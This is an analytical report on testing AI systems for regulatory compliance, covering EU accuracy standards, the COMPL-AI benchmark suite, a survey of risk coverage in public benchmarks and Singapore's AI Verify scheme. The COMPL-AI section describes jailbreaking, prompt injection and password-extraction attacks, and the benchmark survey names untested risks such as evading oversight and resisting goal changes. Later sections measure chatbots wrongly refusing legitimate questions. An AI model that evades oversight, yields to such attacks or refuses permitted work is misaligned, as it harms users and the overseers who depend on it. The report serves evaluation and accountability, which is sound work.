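prEN 18229-2 no longer deals with accuracy. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists its subject in July 2026 as transparency. Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of that project and gives the same date for a separate draft on robustness. Anyone looking for the accuracy standard can easily get the wrong document, because DIN still offers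 the 2026 draft of prEN 18229-2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", with a summary that describes transparency.

The new part's drafters probably have earlier text to work from, since a comment period on the combined draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. Accuracy is still behind other subjects. On 7 May 2026 the cybersecurity draft went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies consult and vote (CEN, *prEN 18282*). The logging draft followed on 28 May (CEN, *prEN 18229-1*).

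EN 18286, the quality-management standard, gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that its enquiry would begin within weeks, and the Commission published the reference a year later. The two bodies were then making an "exceptional and temporary" effort to speed up the AI standards. At the same pace, the accuracy draft would have to enter its enquiry around the end of 2026 to be ready when the Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027. That is possible but optimistic for a project that began in August 2026. Makers of medical software have until August 2028.

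A reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 could help. According to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026), it would cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four and let companies use some intermediate results to show conformity before a standard is finished. But Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it, and that could easily take until after the duties begin.

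### Process in the standard, thresholds in the sector

The new draft will contain terminology, requirements and guidance and is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to DIN's summary, the 2025 plan for the combined draft also included a method for adapting the general requirements to particular domains. The description of the new draft doesn't mention such a method, but that may only be because the description is shorter.

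A standard that must cover both exam marking and cancer detection can hardly include a minimum recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions and that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across fields. They conclude that uniform thresholds can't work and that the standard will mostly support compliance with procedures.

This points to a division of labour close to the one Wasi and colleagues propose, in which general standards define the process and the evidence, while sector rules set the thresholds. The accuracy standard could require every provider to report precision and recall separately, with confidence intervals, results for each group, and the share of positive cases in the test data. A health authority would then decide how many melanomas a screening programme may miss. It knows how well dermatologists detect melanoma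 and how long patients wait for an appointment, and it has a public mandate to weigh the two. Engineers would also benefit, because the test procedure would remain valid when the authority changed the threshold.

Sector rules may never be written. More specific standards could help, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that they will give explicit guidance on values either. The specific documents now in preparation cover technologies rather than sectors. One of the drafts on Luxembourg's list covers evaluation methods for computer vision, which would apply to both melanoma software and cameras on a factory line. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but in early 2026 it was unclear whether anyone was developing them.

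The division of labour is thus most convincing for products such as medical devices, which already have specialised regulators. For hiring or exam software, the provider would still set the threshold, but the standard could at least require it to state the trade-off it has accepted, such as 20 missed cancers against 396 false alarms in the melanoma example. Regulators and engineers could then check the figures and argue about whether the trade-off is right.

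### The dispute over who writes the standards

A standard can involve value judgments even if it sets no thresholds. If the accuracy standard recommended balanced accuracy for rare conditions, every provider that followed it would weigh missed cases according to how rare the condition is. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that existing standards already recommend some combined metrics. It therefore matters who sits on Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to write AI standards.

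Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 78 of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, while civil society accounted for 9% (Euronews, 2025). Headcounts are a crude measure of influence in a committee that works by consensus, and many of the people who know how to test AI work for companies. But engineering knowledge doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute while the Act was still under negotiation, that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

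The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that groups representing consumers, trade unions, children and equality bodies were taking part, far more than is usual for product safety. This is compatible with the 9% figure, because civil society has rarely had much presence in such committees.

Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It argued that the drafting of harmonised standards should be as open as other lawmaking, because the EU's Court of Justice had treated such standards as part of EU law in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment.

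In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail as well as review the finished standards. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Parliament or a member state can also object after publication. But the Commission described standardisation as a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based", and said it had no power to interfere with technical content if a draft complies with the Act and the Commission's request. It had earlier refused the group's request for minutes and affiliations, saying that the responsible department did not hold them, although officials from that department attend the meetings.

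The Commission's distinction between legal requirements and technical content makes sense for something like the format of a log file, but it works badly for accuracy, because the technical choice of a metric also determines whose errors count. The Commission can refuse a standard that contradicts the Act, but few metrics would contradict a requirement as broad as "appropriate" accuracy.

In a letter of May 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for its "constructive engagement". But on 27 November she asked the Commission to secure more transparency from the organisations that develop the standards. Prompt Media reports that the Commission's October reform would introduce new transparency duties for standards bodies and stronger obligations to involve civil society,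 academics and public authorities. Publishing names, clients and minutes would cost little and could start before the reform passes. It would show who argued for which metric, though it would not by itself bring more patients or job applicants onto the committee.

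## COMPL-AI: turning the EU AI Act into benchmark scores

Until the EU's standards are ready, providers have to find their own tests for most of the AI Act's requirements. For large language models, they can start with COMPL-AI, free software that runs a model through existing benchmarks and groups the scores under the Act's principles. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI released it in October 2024. INSAIT (2024) announced it as the first framework for evaluating whether generative AI complies with the Act. It covers most of the steps from legal requirement to score, but has no threshold for compliance.

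### From six principles to 27 benchmarks

COMPL-AI's structure comes from Recital 27 of the Act, which names seven ethical principles for AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) kept the six that the recital defines and left out accountability. They went through the Act's articles and annexes, restated each duty as a property that AI researchers already study, and assigned it to a principle. This produced 18 technical requirements, eight of them under transparency. Human oversight has none because Guldimann and colleagues saw it as a matter for the whole system rather than the model.

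Each requirement has a tag showing whether it applies to high-risk systems, all general-purpose models or only those with systemic risk. The developer of a chatbot and a company that builds hiring software on top of it can therefore select different requirements.

In the last step, the researchers found tests for 12 of the 18 requirements. Four others call for documents, such as a general description of the model or a form on the energy used in training. The remaining two, corrigibility and explainability, have no usable test. INSAIT counts 27 benchmarks, though Guldimann and colleagues ran at most 23 on any model.

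Some of these translations are looser than others. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, but the copyright benchmark checks whether a model recites passages from books. Corrigibility comes from Article 7, which lists factors the Commission weighs before adding a use to the high-risk list. One factor is whether the outcome of using a system is easy to correct or reverse. The article doesn't oblige providers to make it so, which means that even a perfect test of corrigibility might not measure compliance with any legal duty.

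### Article 15 as a password game

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behavior by exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker could target credit-scoring software by corrupting its training data, breaking into its server or submitting a loan application worded to manipulate the result. Because COMPL-AI tests a model in isolation, Guldimann and colleagues narrowed the duty to attacks that need only text. These are jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get around the model's restrictions, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the developer's.

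Two of COMPL-AI's benchmarks, TensorTrust and LLM RuLES, test whether a model follows the rules it is given. TensorTrust comes from an online game in which a model guards a secret password and must reply "access granted" only to someone who enters it. Players wrote 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences. COMPL-AI runs attacks from the game against a model, and the score is the share in which the model neither reveals the password nor grants access without it. LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios with fixed rules, such as keeping a secret or refereeing a game of rock-paper-scissors, and its score is the share of test cases in which the model breaks no rules.

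A model's result for resilience to attack is the average of its scores on TensorTrust and LLM RuLES. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.66 and 0.88, which gives 0.77. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 0.84 and 0.76, which gives 0.80. Claude 3 Opus ranks higher when the two tests count equally, but GPT-4 Turbo would rank higher if LLM RuLES counted for more than about 60% of the result.

An engineer can use these results directly, because every successful attack is an example to fix. A regulator would find it harder to decide whether 0.84 is "appropriate". That score means 16% of the attacks worked, so someone who tried ten at random would have an 83% chance of at least one success. The tests also leave out whatever the provider has built around the model. A filter that blocks suspicious messages could make the finished product safer than the model alone, while access to a customer's email could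 make the same weakness much more dangerous.

### Twelve models and equal weights

Guldimann and colleagues convert every benchmark result to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. They average the benchmarks to score a requirement, the requirements to score a principle, and the principles to get an overall score. They use simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements.

COMPL-AI tested 12 models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

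| Requirement | What the tests check | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether the model copes with changes in wording and gives consistent answers | 0.53–0.90 |
| Resilience to attack | Prompt injection and rule-following | 0.27–0.80 |
| Copyright | Whether it recites passages from books | 0.98–1.00 |
| User privacy | Whether it reveals email addresses | 1.00 for all |
| Capabilities | Knowledge, reasoning and coding | 0.48–0.91 |
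| Interpretability | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy | 0.61–0.98 |
| Disclosure of AI | Whether it denies being human | 0.36–1.00 |
| Traceability | Whether its text carries a watermark | 0.00 for all |
| Absence of bias | Prejudiced answers and completions | 0.65–0.86 |
| Fairness | Equal treatment in income predictions and recommendations | 0.37–0.63 |
| Harmful content | Toxic completions and responses to harmful instructions | 0.96–0.99 |

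Training data suitability, the twelfth requirement with a test, has no results because the researchers had no access to any model's training data.

Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, a much narrower spread than for most of the individual requirements. The password attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 69% of the time, but its overall score was still 0.72. In its report on the launch, The Decoder rightly highlighted cybersecurity and fairness, where many models scored only about 50%.

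Weighting the principles equally also gives the requirements unequal weights. Harmful content is the only scored requirement under its principle, so it accounts for a fifth of the overall score, while resilience to attack shares its principle with robustness and accounts for a tenth. For a model tested on every benchmark, the one for toxic completions determines 10% of the overall score and the one for general knowledge 1%. The Act neither ranks its requirements nor prescribes this ratio, which depends on how many tests the researchers happened to find for each principle. Averaging the requirements directly would give GPT-4 Turbo 0.81 instead of 0.84, and Guldimann and colleagues report both figures. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an alignment index that is partly based on the Act and involves the same kind of choice, since it weights its four dimensions equally.

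Some individual scores also need careful interpretation. The income test measures fairness by comparing the model's predictions for men and women, so a model that put everyone in the same income bracket would get a perfect score. Mistral-7B scored 1.00 on this test and 0.02 on the recommendation test, which average to an unremarkable 0.51.

### Privacy, watermarks and missing tests

The researchers test for memorised personal data by giving a model the prompt "The email address of [name] is" and checking whether it supplies the real address. They took the names from the Pile, a public collection of text that many open-model developers have trained on, but they didn't know what data most of the 12 models had been trained on. All 12 scored 1, which Guldimann and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's inability to detect memorisation in any model. A model that reveals memorised personal data,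 such as someone's medical records, could therefore also score 1.

Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. A common method is a watermark, a slight statistical bias in the model's choice of words that a detector can pick up. COMPL-AI's traceability test measures how often the detector recognises the model's text, before and after paraphrasing. If the detector wrongly flags more than 1% of human texts, the score is zero, because innocent people might face accusations of plagiarism. COMPL-AI uses thresholds like this only within individual tests, where they affect the score but don't decide whether a model complies with the Act.

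None of the 12 models had a built-in watermark, so they all scored 0 and the 1% made no difference. The researchers considered existing watermarking methods unworkable for the open models because these methods rely on software wrapped around the model. The zeros don't show a breach of the law, since Article 50 did not apply until August 2026 at the earliest.

COMPL-AI leaves requirements without a result out of the average. These include corrigibility, explainability and the suitability of training data, though the researchers could have tested the last if providers had disclosed their data. When they tried the test on a sample of the Pile, they found little toxic text, but the sample described some groups considerably more positively than others. A provider might therefore lower its average by disclosing its data, and can avoid that risk by keeping the data secret.

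A lack of evidence can therefore appear as a 1, a 0 or a blank, and the choice affects the average. For Mistral-7B, the mean of the nine requirements on which the models differed is 0.72. Adding only the 1 for privacy raises it to 0.75, and adding only the 0 for traceability lowers it to 0.65. Adding both gives 0.68, the average by requirement that Guldimann and colleagues report. If a regulator set a pass mark of 0.7, Mistral-7B would pass or fail depending on how the formula treated two requirements on which all the models scored the same.

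Including the same score in every model's average can change their order, because the models did not all take the same tests. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on capabilities and on disclosing that it is an AI, and both scored 0 on traceability. Yet Claude's transparency score is lower, at 0.64 to GPT-4 Turbo's 0.71. The researchers couldn't run the interpretability tests on Claude, so the zero counts for a third of its transparency score but a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's. Without traceability, Claude would be marginally ahead, at about 0.96 to 0.95.

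Missing tests also explain most of the gap between the two models on robustness, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 and Claude 0.81. Claude had results for only two of the five tests, and on those two the models were almost level, averaging about 0.83 and 0.82. Guldimann and colleagues mark incomplete scores with a symbol and say they did not intend to rank models, but a reader who sees only the totals could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

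### Later versions and a bank's own weights

In March 2026, COMPL-AI's code repository described a version built on Inspect, a framework for running AI evaluations, with 23 benchmarks "and growing" and a public leaderboard. Its developers were looking to extend their mapping of the EU's code of practice. They had also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a headline about "regulatory flaws", INSAIT reported that these models produced less toxic content than the Llama and Qwen models on which they were based.

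The French bank BNP Paribas has adapted COMPL-AI for its own decisions. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for bank staff who approve language models but don't run the tests themselves. When someone asked in an earlier review why a model scored 0.50 on disclosing that it was an AI, the staff had to search a 209-line log for the ten responses behind the score. The dashboard lets a reviewer open a score and see the benchmarks and a response from the model.

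The bank weights its headline score 35% for resilience to attack, 25% for toxicity, 20% for privacy and 20% for robustness. It divides the score into three bands at 40 and 70 points, thresholds that Quériaux and colleagues call policy choices rather than properties of the Act. All four small open models they tested scored in the middle, orange band.

However, two of the four components were the same for every model. The bank's software couldn't supply the word probabilities that the proper robustness test needs, so a simpler check replaced it, and every model scored 1.00. The privacy score of 0.728 came from scanning 230 artificial bank documents and did not depend on the model. In the table below, the first column of figures shows the bank's score, and the other two are derived from the same test results.

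| Model | Bank's weights | Equal weights | Bank's weights without robustness and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4 | 71.3 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 | 71.3 | 53.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.0 | 70.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 65.1 | 40.6 |

With equal weights, three of the four models would have reached the green band. Without the two constant scores, Qwen would have been barely above the lowest band. The bank may choose its own weights, and it records them with every run, so an outsider can redo the calculation. But anyone who sees only "orange" will not know that the two constant scores added 34.6 points to every model's total.

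Quériaux and colleagues label the substitute robustness check as a fallback on the dashboard. They also send corrigibility and explainability to named human reviewers, and mark the results as attestations so nobody mistakes them for measurements. Both practices are better than leaving a score blank or reporting a 1 without explanation.

They then asked ten of the bank's staff factual questions about a set of results. The participants answered 70% correctly with the dashboard and 45% with the raw files. But only three of the ten correctly counted the benchmarks that had run when using the dashboard, compared to seven with the files. That difference could be chance in such a small group, which included nine AI researchers and no confirmed compliance staff. It may still reflect a real weakness of the dashboard, because a summary by requirement makes it harder to see how few tests it is based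 on.

### Which risks public benchmarks cover

The COMPL-AI team started with the law and looked for tests, while Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) started with the tests. In *Bench-2-CoP*, they took 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and asked which risks in the EU's code of practice each question could help assess. The code, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk, lists 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine "propensities", or tendencies, such as discriminating.

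To choose the benchmarks, Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They selected five that these companies used and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. Three of the six, MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA, are also part of COMPL-AI.

No team could sort so many questions by hand, so they had a language model do it. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then compared three models' labels with the experts' and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

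κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. If two labellers would agree 60% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.75 means they agree 90% of the time. This agreement is good, but Gemini still missed about a quarter of the capability labels the experts assigned.

In the latest version of the study, an average of 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, which means presenting false information as fact. Another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could have several labels, so the categories overlap. The capabilities behind the most severe risks had few questions or none:

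| Category in the code | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Seeking power or resisting changes to its goals | 15 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding or clashing with other AI systems | 0 |

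Errors by Gemini are unlikely to explain the zeros. If the benchmarks contained ten questions on evading oversight and Gemini had a 24% chance of missing each one independently, it would miss all ten less than once in a million times. To produce a zero by mistake, it would have to systematically misclassify questions in that category. The zeros are also plausible because a multiple-choice exam can hardly show whether a model would hide its actions from the people supervising it.

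The large question counts are less trustworthy. Most of the questions on hallucination are factual questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Prandi and colleagues concede that a wrong answer may only show a lack of knowledge. They also found that most of the 813 questions on "misalignment with human intent" test knowledge of ethical theories. Those 813 make up all but 31 of the 844 questions that they count towards the risk of losing control of AI.

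Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, the same number it labelled as tests of hallucination. Prandi and colleagues take this to mean that harmful use is a priority in the exam. A labelling error seems more likely, because an academic question reveals little about whether a model is inclined to cause harm.

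The choice of benchmarks also affects the counts. MMLU's 115,700 questions appear to include around 100,000 practice questions that come with the dataset but aren't part of the test. These inflate the totals but can't create a zero, whereas leaving out other benchmarks can. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety, although coding is an obvious part of automating AI research. Their survey also lists SecureBio, a test that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but it is not among the six benchmarks. The count of 17 questions on chemical, biological and nuclear threats therefore probably understates what developers had already reported.

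The sample excluded developers' private tests. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that these don't fill a gap in public accountability. That is fair, because outsiders can't use confidential results to compare models, but it doesn't show that the companies leave these risks untested. EU officials can ask for unpublished results, while customers and rival engineers usually can't.

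COMPL-AI's original tests would not have filled the gap either. Its cybersecurity benchmarks measure how well a model withstands attacks, whereas the code covers how well it can carry them out. A model could get a perfect score for resilience and still be highly capable of hacking.

### An official welcome without legal force

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed COMPL-AI when it came out, and the OECD lists it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD, *COMPL-AI*). Neither the welcome nor the listing gives a provider any legal protection. Providers gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards or common specifications that the Commission adopts, and COMPL-AI is neither. Guldimann and colleagues state in a footnote that it is "not an official auditing software" and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding.

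LatticeFlow AI (2024) was less cautious in its launch publicity, calling the results the first "compliance-centered" evaluation of public models. That description could easily lead a customer to read a score of 0.84 as 84% compliant. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because the providers had not disclosed enough about training, not because of a benchmark score. But the duties for general-purpose models only began in August 2025, so this conclusion was more of a warning than a finding that anyone had broken the law.

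The individual tests are still useful to engineers, who can run them on two versions of a model to see whether a change made it easier to attack. For regulators, the most valuable part is the mapping, because it shows which tests have been proposed for each duty and which duties have none. Regulators could ignore the overall score and ask for results by requirement, with a separate label for anything the provider couldn't test.

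They could also improve the existing privacy test. COMPL-AI's code lets the user supply the personal data to check for, so a regulator could require the provider to run the test on personal records from the model's actual training data. A score of 1 would then be some evidence that the model doesn't reveal those records.

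## Singapore's AI Verify: joining company indicators to tests and audits

Singapore's AI Verify assesses the organisation that uses an AI system as well as the system itself, whereas COMPL-AI tests only the language model. The organisation answers questions about how it manages the system, supports the answers with documents and adds the results of technical tests. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for Singapore's digital economy, created the scheme, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, develops the tools. AI Verify is voluntary and a poor result carries no penalty, so its influence depends on whether customers, auditors and regulators find the results useful.

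### Documents and technical tests

One half of AI Verify is a checklist of processes based on 11 principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability. Each principle has a list of outcomes for the organisation to achieve. Outcome 4.1, for example, recommends that organisations "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms", according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). As evidence, the organisation can provide a written policy, meeting minutes or a test report. An auditor can check these documents without access to the model, and for a principle like accountability there is little else to check. But a test report is evidence of regular testing even if the results are very poor.

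The other half is a software toolkit that measures fairness, explainability and robustness. IMDA designed it for "traditional" AI, such as a program that approves or rejects loans, whose outputs the toolkit can compare with known right answers. That comparison is much harder with a language model, which can word a correct answer in many ways. In 2024 IMDA therefore launched Project Moonshot, an open-source program for testing language models and the applications built on them. Moonshot runs benchmarks and supports red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

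The starter kit, which reached version 1.0 in January 2026, explains which tests to run on such applications. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. IMDA recommends testing the whole application first and then its parts, such as the filters that block unsafe answers. IMDA intends to offer the tests through Moonshot. In January, however, the five benchmarks it was writing itself, on subjects such as Singapore's law and locally offensive content, were still unfinished.

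### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Much of the starter kit comes from a pilot that IMDA and the foundation began in February 2025 to see how companies test their applications in practice. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were based in Singapore. The tests had to cover the finished application as well as the model inside it, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application.

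All but one of the applications were already in use, though seven were limited to a trial version or selected users. Five served customers or the public, and 12 involved a person before the output had any effect. The bank Standard Chartered brought a program that drafts emails to wealthy clients (AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025)). Changi Airport brought a public chatbot that answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport (AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025)).

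Some of the participants already knew AI Verify well. The technology company NCS had tried an early version of the AI Verify software on a transport project, and Standard Chartered had supported the framework, according to statements IMDA published. Companies that volunteer for this kind of exercise are probably better at testing than most, so the difficulties they reported are likely to be worse at other companies.

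Inaccuracy was the most common concern, listed for 15 of the 17 applications. Each pair of companies chose its own metrics:

| Application | Risk | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
| Standard Chartered's email drafts | Inaccuracy | Rate of invented or contradictory statements |
| Standard Chartered's email drafts | Inconsistency | Similarity of several drafts from the same input |
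| Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether the right amounts, dates and names appear |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |

The first metric is the one New York prescribes for hiring software, but MIND Interview chose it because recruitment laws in many places deal with bias.

Testers used public benchmarks on only five of the 17 applications, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. A public benchmark can't test whether a chatbot knows which terminal a flight leaves from. Testers more often simulated unusual situations (ten applications), used data specific to the application (nine) or tried red teaming (seven). These tests are much closer to real use than COMPL-AI's, but a regulator couldn't use them to compare two products.

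### What the testers found hard

Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Changi General Hospital, which uses AI to summarise medical reports, had historical records, but experts still had to annotate some of them before software could score the answers. Other teams struggled with confidentiality, slow access to the application or too little time from experts. Three had trouble repeating their results because the application gave different answers to the same input.

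For 13 or 14 of the applications (the foundation's table and text differ by one), the testers used a language model to judge the answers. This is far cheaper than asking experts, and fatigue doesn't affect the results, but the model can make errors that are hard to notice. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a judge that scores a summary by how many of the report's main points it includes, weighting them all equally. A summary of a colonoscopy report could score well while stating the wrong number of polyps, which would make it useless to the doctor. Most teams had experts check a sample of the judge's decisions.

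At the hospital, the testing firm SoftServe relied less on the judge by checking the application's two steps separately. The application extracts facts from medical reports, then recommends how to monitor the patient. SoftServe compared the extracted facts with an expert's list. It then applied the medical guideline's decision tree to those facts and compared the outcome with the application's recommendation. Ordinary scripts could make both comparisons. The results were also more useful to engineers because they showed whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

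Most teams used only a few hundred test cases, and many spent 50 to 100 hours in total. By the rule of three, a few hundred cases can rule out only failure rates above roughly 1%. In a guest essay in the foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. The right number is about 92,000, because *n* has to satisfy 0.9999ⁿ = 0.0001. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure is only 63%. The correction strengthens his broader point that testers can't find rare failures by brute force.

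IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see any test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but the pilot therefore provides evidence about how firms choose and run tests, not about whether the 17 applications were safe. Participants also called for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. The pilot couldn't show how much testers' results differ now, because only two applications had more than one testing firm, and the two firms at Changi Airport did different jobs. PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot, while Guardrails AI simulated a wide range of customers.

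The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, began in July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). It has produced case studies from fields including recruitment, education and legal services (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*). In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make results more reproducible and comparable (Computer Weekly, *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*). The standard would meet the participants' request if it specified details such as how to instruct a judge model and how often to repeat a test.

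### Who sets the pass mark

In the starter kit, IMDA rejects a universal threshold because an error in a medical chatbot matters more than one in a poetry app. Each organisation sets its own threshold before testing, so that it can't choose one to fit the results. It may change the threshold later if it documents the evidence for the change. For severe harms, such as illegal content or encouragement of self-harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate" of zero failures on the benchmark.

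If there is no obvious absolute threshold, an organisation can compare its application with human performance, competing products, the underlying model or the application's previous version. IMDA also allows it to base the threshold on a quick trial with part of the test data. That option is the weakest, because the application's own performance then influences the standard it has to meet. Comparison with competitors can also set too low a standard if the whole market is poor.

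Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines a percentage threshold with a stricter rule for high-stakes subjects. It uses 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, and by default 95% of the responses must be safe. A chatbot could therefore fail 80 prompts and still pass. But a single failure on a high-stakes subject, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score. The 95% threshold does not mean that one in 20 ordinary answers may be unsafe, because few citizens try to provoke the chatbot.

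Engineers can work with this approach because it takes the application's purpose into account. Regulators get a dated threshold and a record of any changes, which is more than the EU AI Act currently guarantees for most high-risk uses. However, they cannot assume that a pass means the same thing at two different companies.

### From controls to evidence

AI Verify is one of several frameworks that companies use to organise this kind of evidence. Another is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and sets no pass marks. Under its "Measure" function, an organisation chooses metrics for the most significant risks it has identified, records which risks it can't measure, tests the system in conditions similar to real use, tracks the risks over time and checks whether the metrics are working.

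ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure and when to evaluate the results, and to keep records as evidence. Independent auditors can certify compliance, and Changi Airport Group was the first enterprise in Singapore to obtain the certificate, according to Computer Weekly. Like EN 18286, the standard covers management, so passengers can't learn from the certificate how often the chatbot is wrong.

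ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, starts from individual controls, and its AI Audit Toolkit is a library of them for auditors to check. If a control requires a manager to approve every change to a model, an auditor might pick 25 changes and ask to see the approval for each. Missing approvals would show that the control doesn't work, even if none of the changes caused harm.

Suppose a bank has a customer assistant that might quote the wrong fee. Under NIST's framework, the bank would identify wrong fees as a risk and choose a metric for them. For ISO/IEC 42001, it would need a plan for measuring them and records of the results. An auditor using ISACA's toolkit would look for proof that the bank's controls, such as a test before each release, were working. The same test report could be used for all three.

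A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to related provisions in another. A company that operates in several countries can use one to avoid collecting the same evidence twice and to find provisions it hasn't covered. IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify and the NIST framework in 2023. The starter kit contains a much rougher version. IMDA describes the kit as aligned with the first two parts of NIST's Measure function and with the controls in section A.6 of ISO/IEC 42001, which cover an AI system's lifecycle.

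However, two matching provisions may differ in how much they demand. If one framework asks for "regular testing" and another for monthly testing by an outsider, a crosswalk may put them in the same row. Monthly outside testing meets both requirements, but a company's regular testing may meet only the first. For the same reason, mapping A to B and B to C doesn't establish that A satisfies C. A crosswalk also doesn't show how good the evidence is. The bank could fill in every row with a test in which the assistant got a fifth of the fees wrong. A crosswalk to the EU's AI Act also wouldn't give a company a presumption of conformity.

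### A bank assistant that must not misstate fees

The table below turns the bank's problem into indicators. The bank and its figures are invented. The bank's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 20,000 of them include one answer about a fee. An error is "harmful" if it leads a customer to expect a lower fee than the bank will charge.

| Item | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The assistant must not misstate a fee or leave out a charge that applies |
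| KPIs | Harmful fee errors per 10,000 conversations; share of answerable fee questions that the assistant refuses |
| Test set | 3,000 questions based on the current fee schedule, with answers that product staff have checked and developers haven't seen |
| Threshold | Before release: no misstated fees and no more than 5% refusals. In use: no more than two harmful errors per 10,000 conversations in any month |
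| Audit evidence | Every test question, answer and score; the versions of the model, instructions and fee schedule; the dated approval of the thresholds; staff decisions on suspected errors |
| Owner | The head of customer service |
| Action on breach | Send fee questions to staff, correct and compensate affected customers, fix the cause, and pass a test with new questions before switching the function back on |

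The bank needs the second KPI because an assistant that refused every question about fees would never misstate a fee. Changi Airport's testers measured false refusals for a similar reason. The head of customer service is the owner because the head of the AI team might be reluctant to switch off the team's own product.

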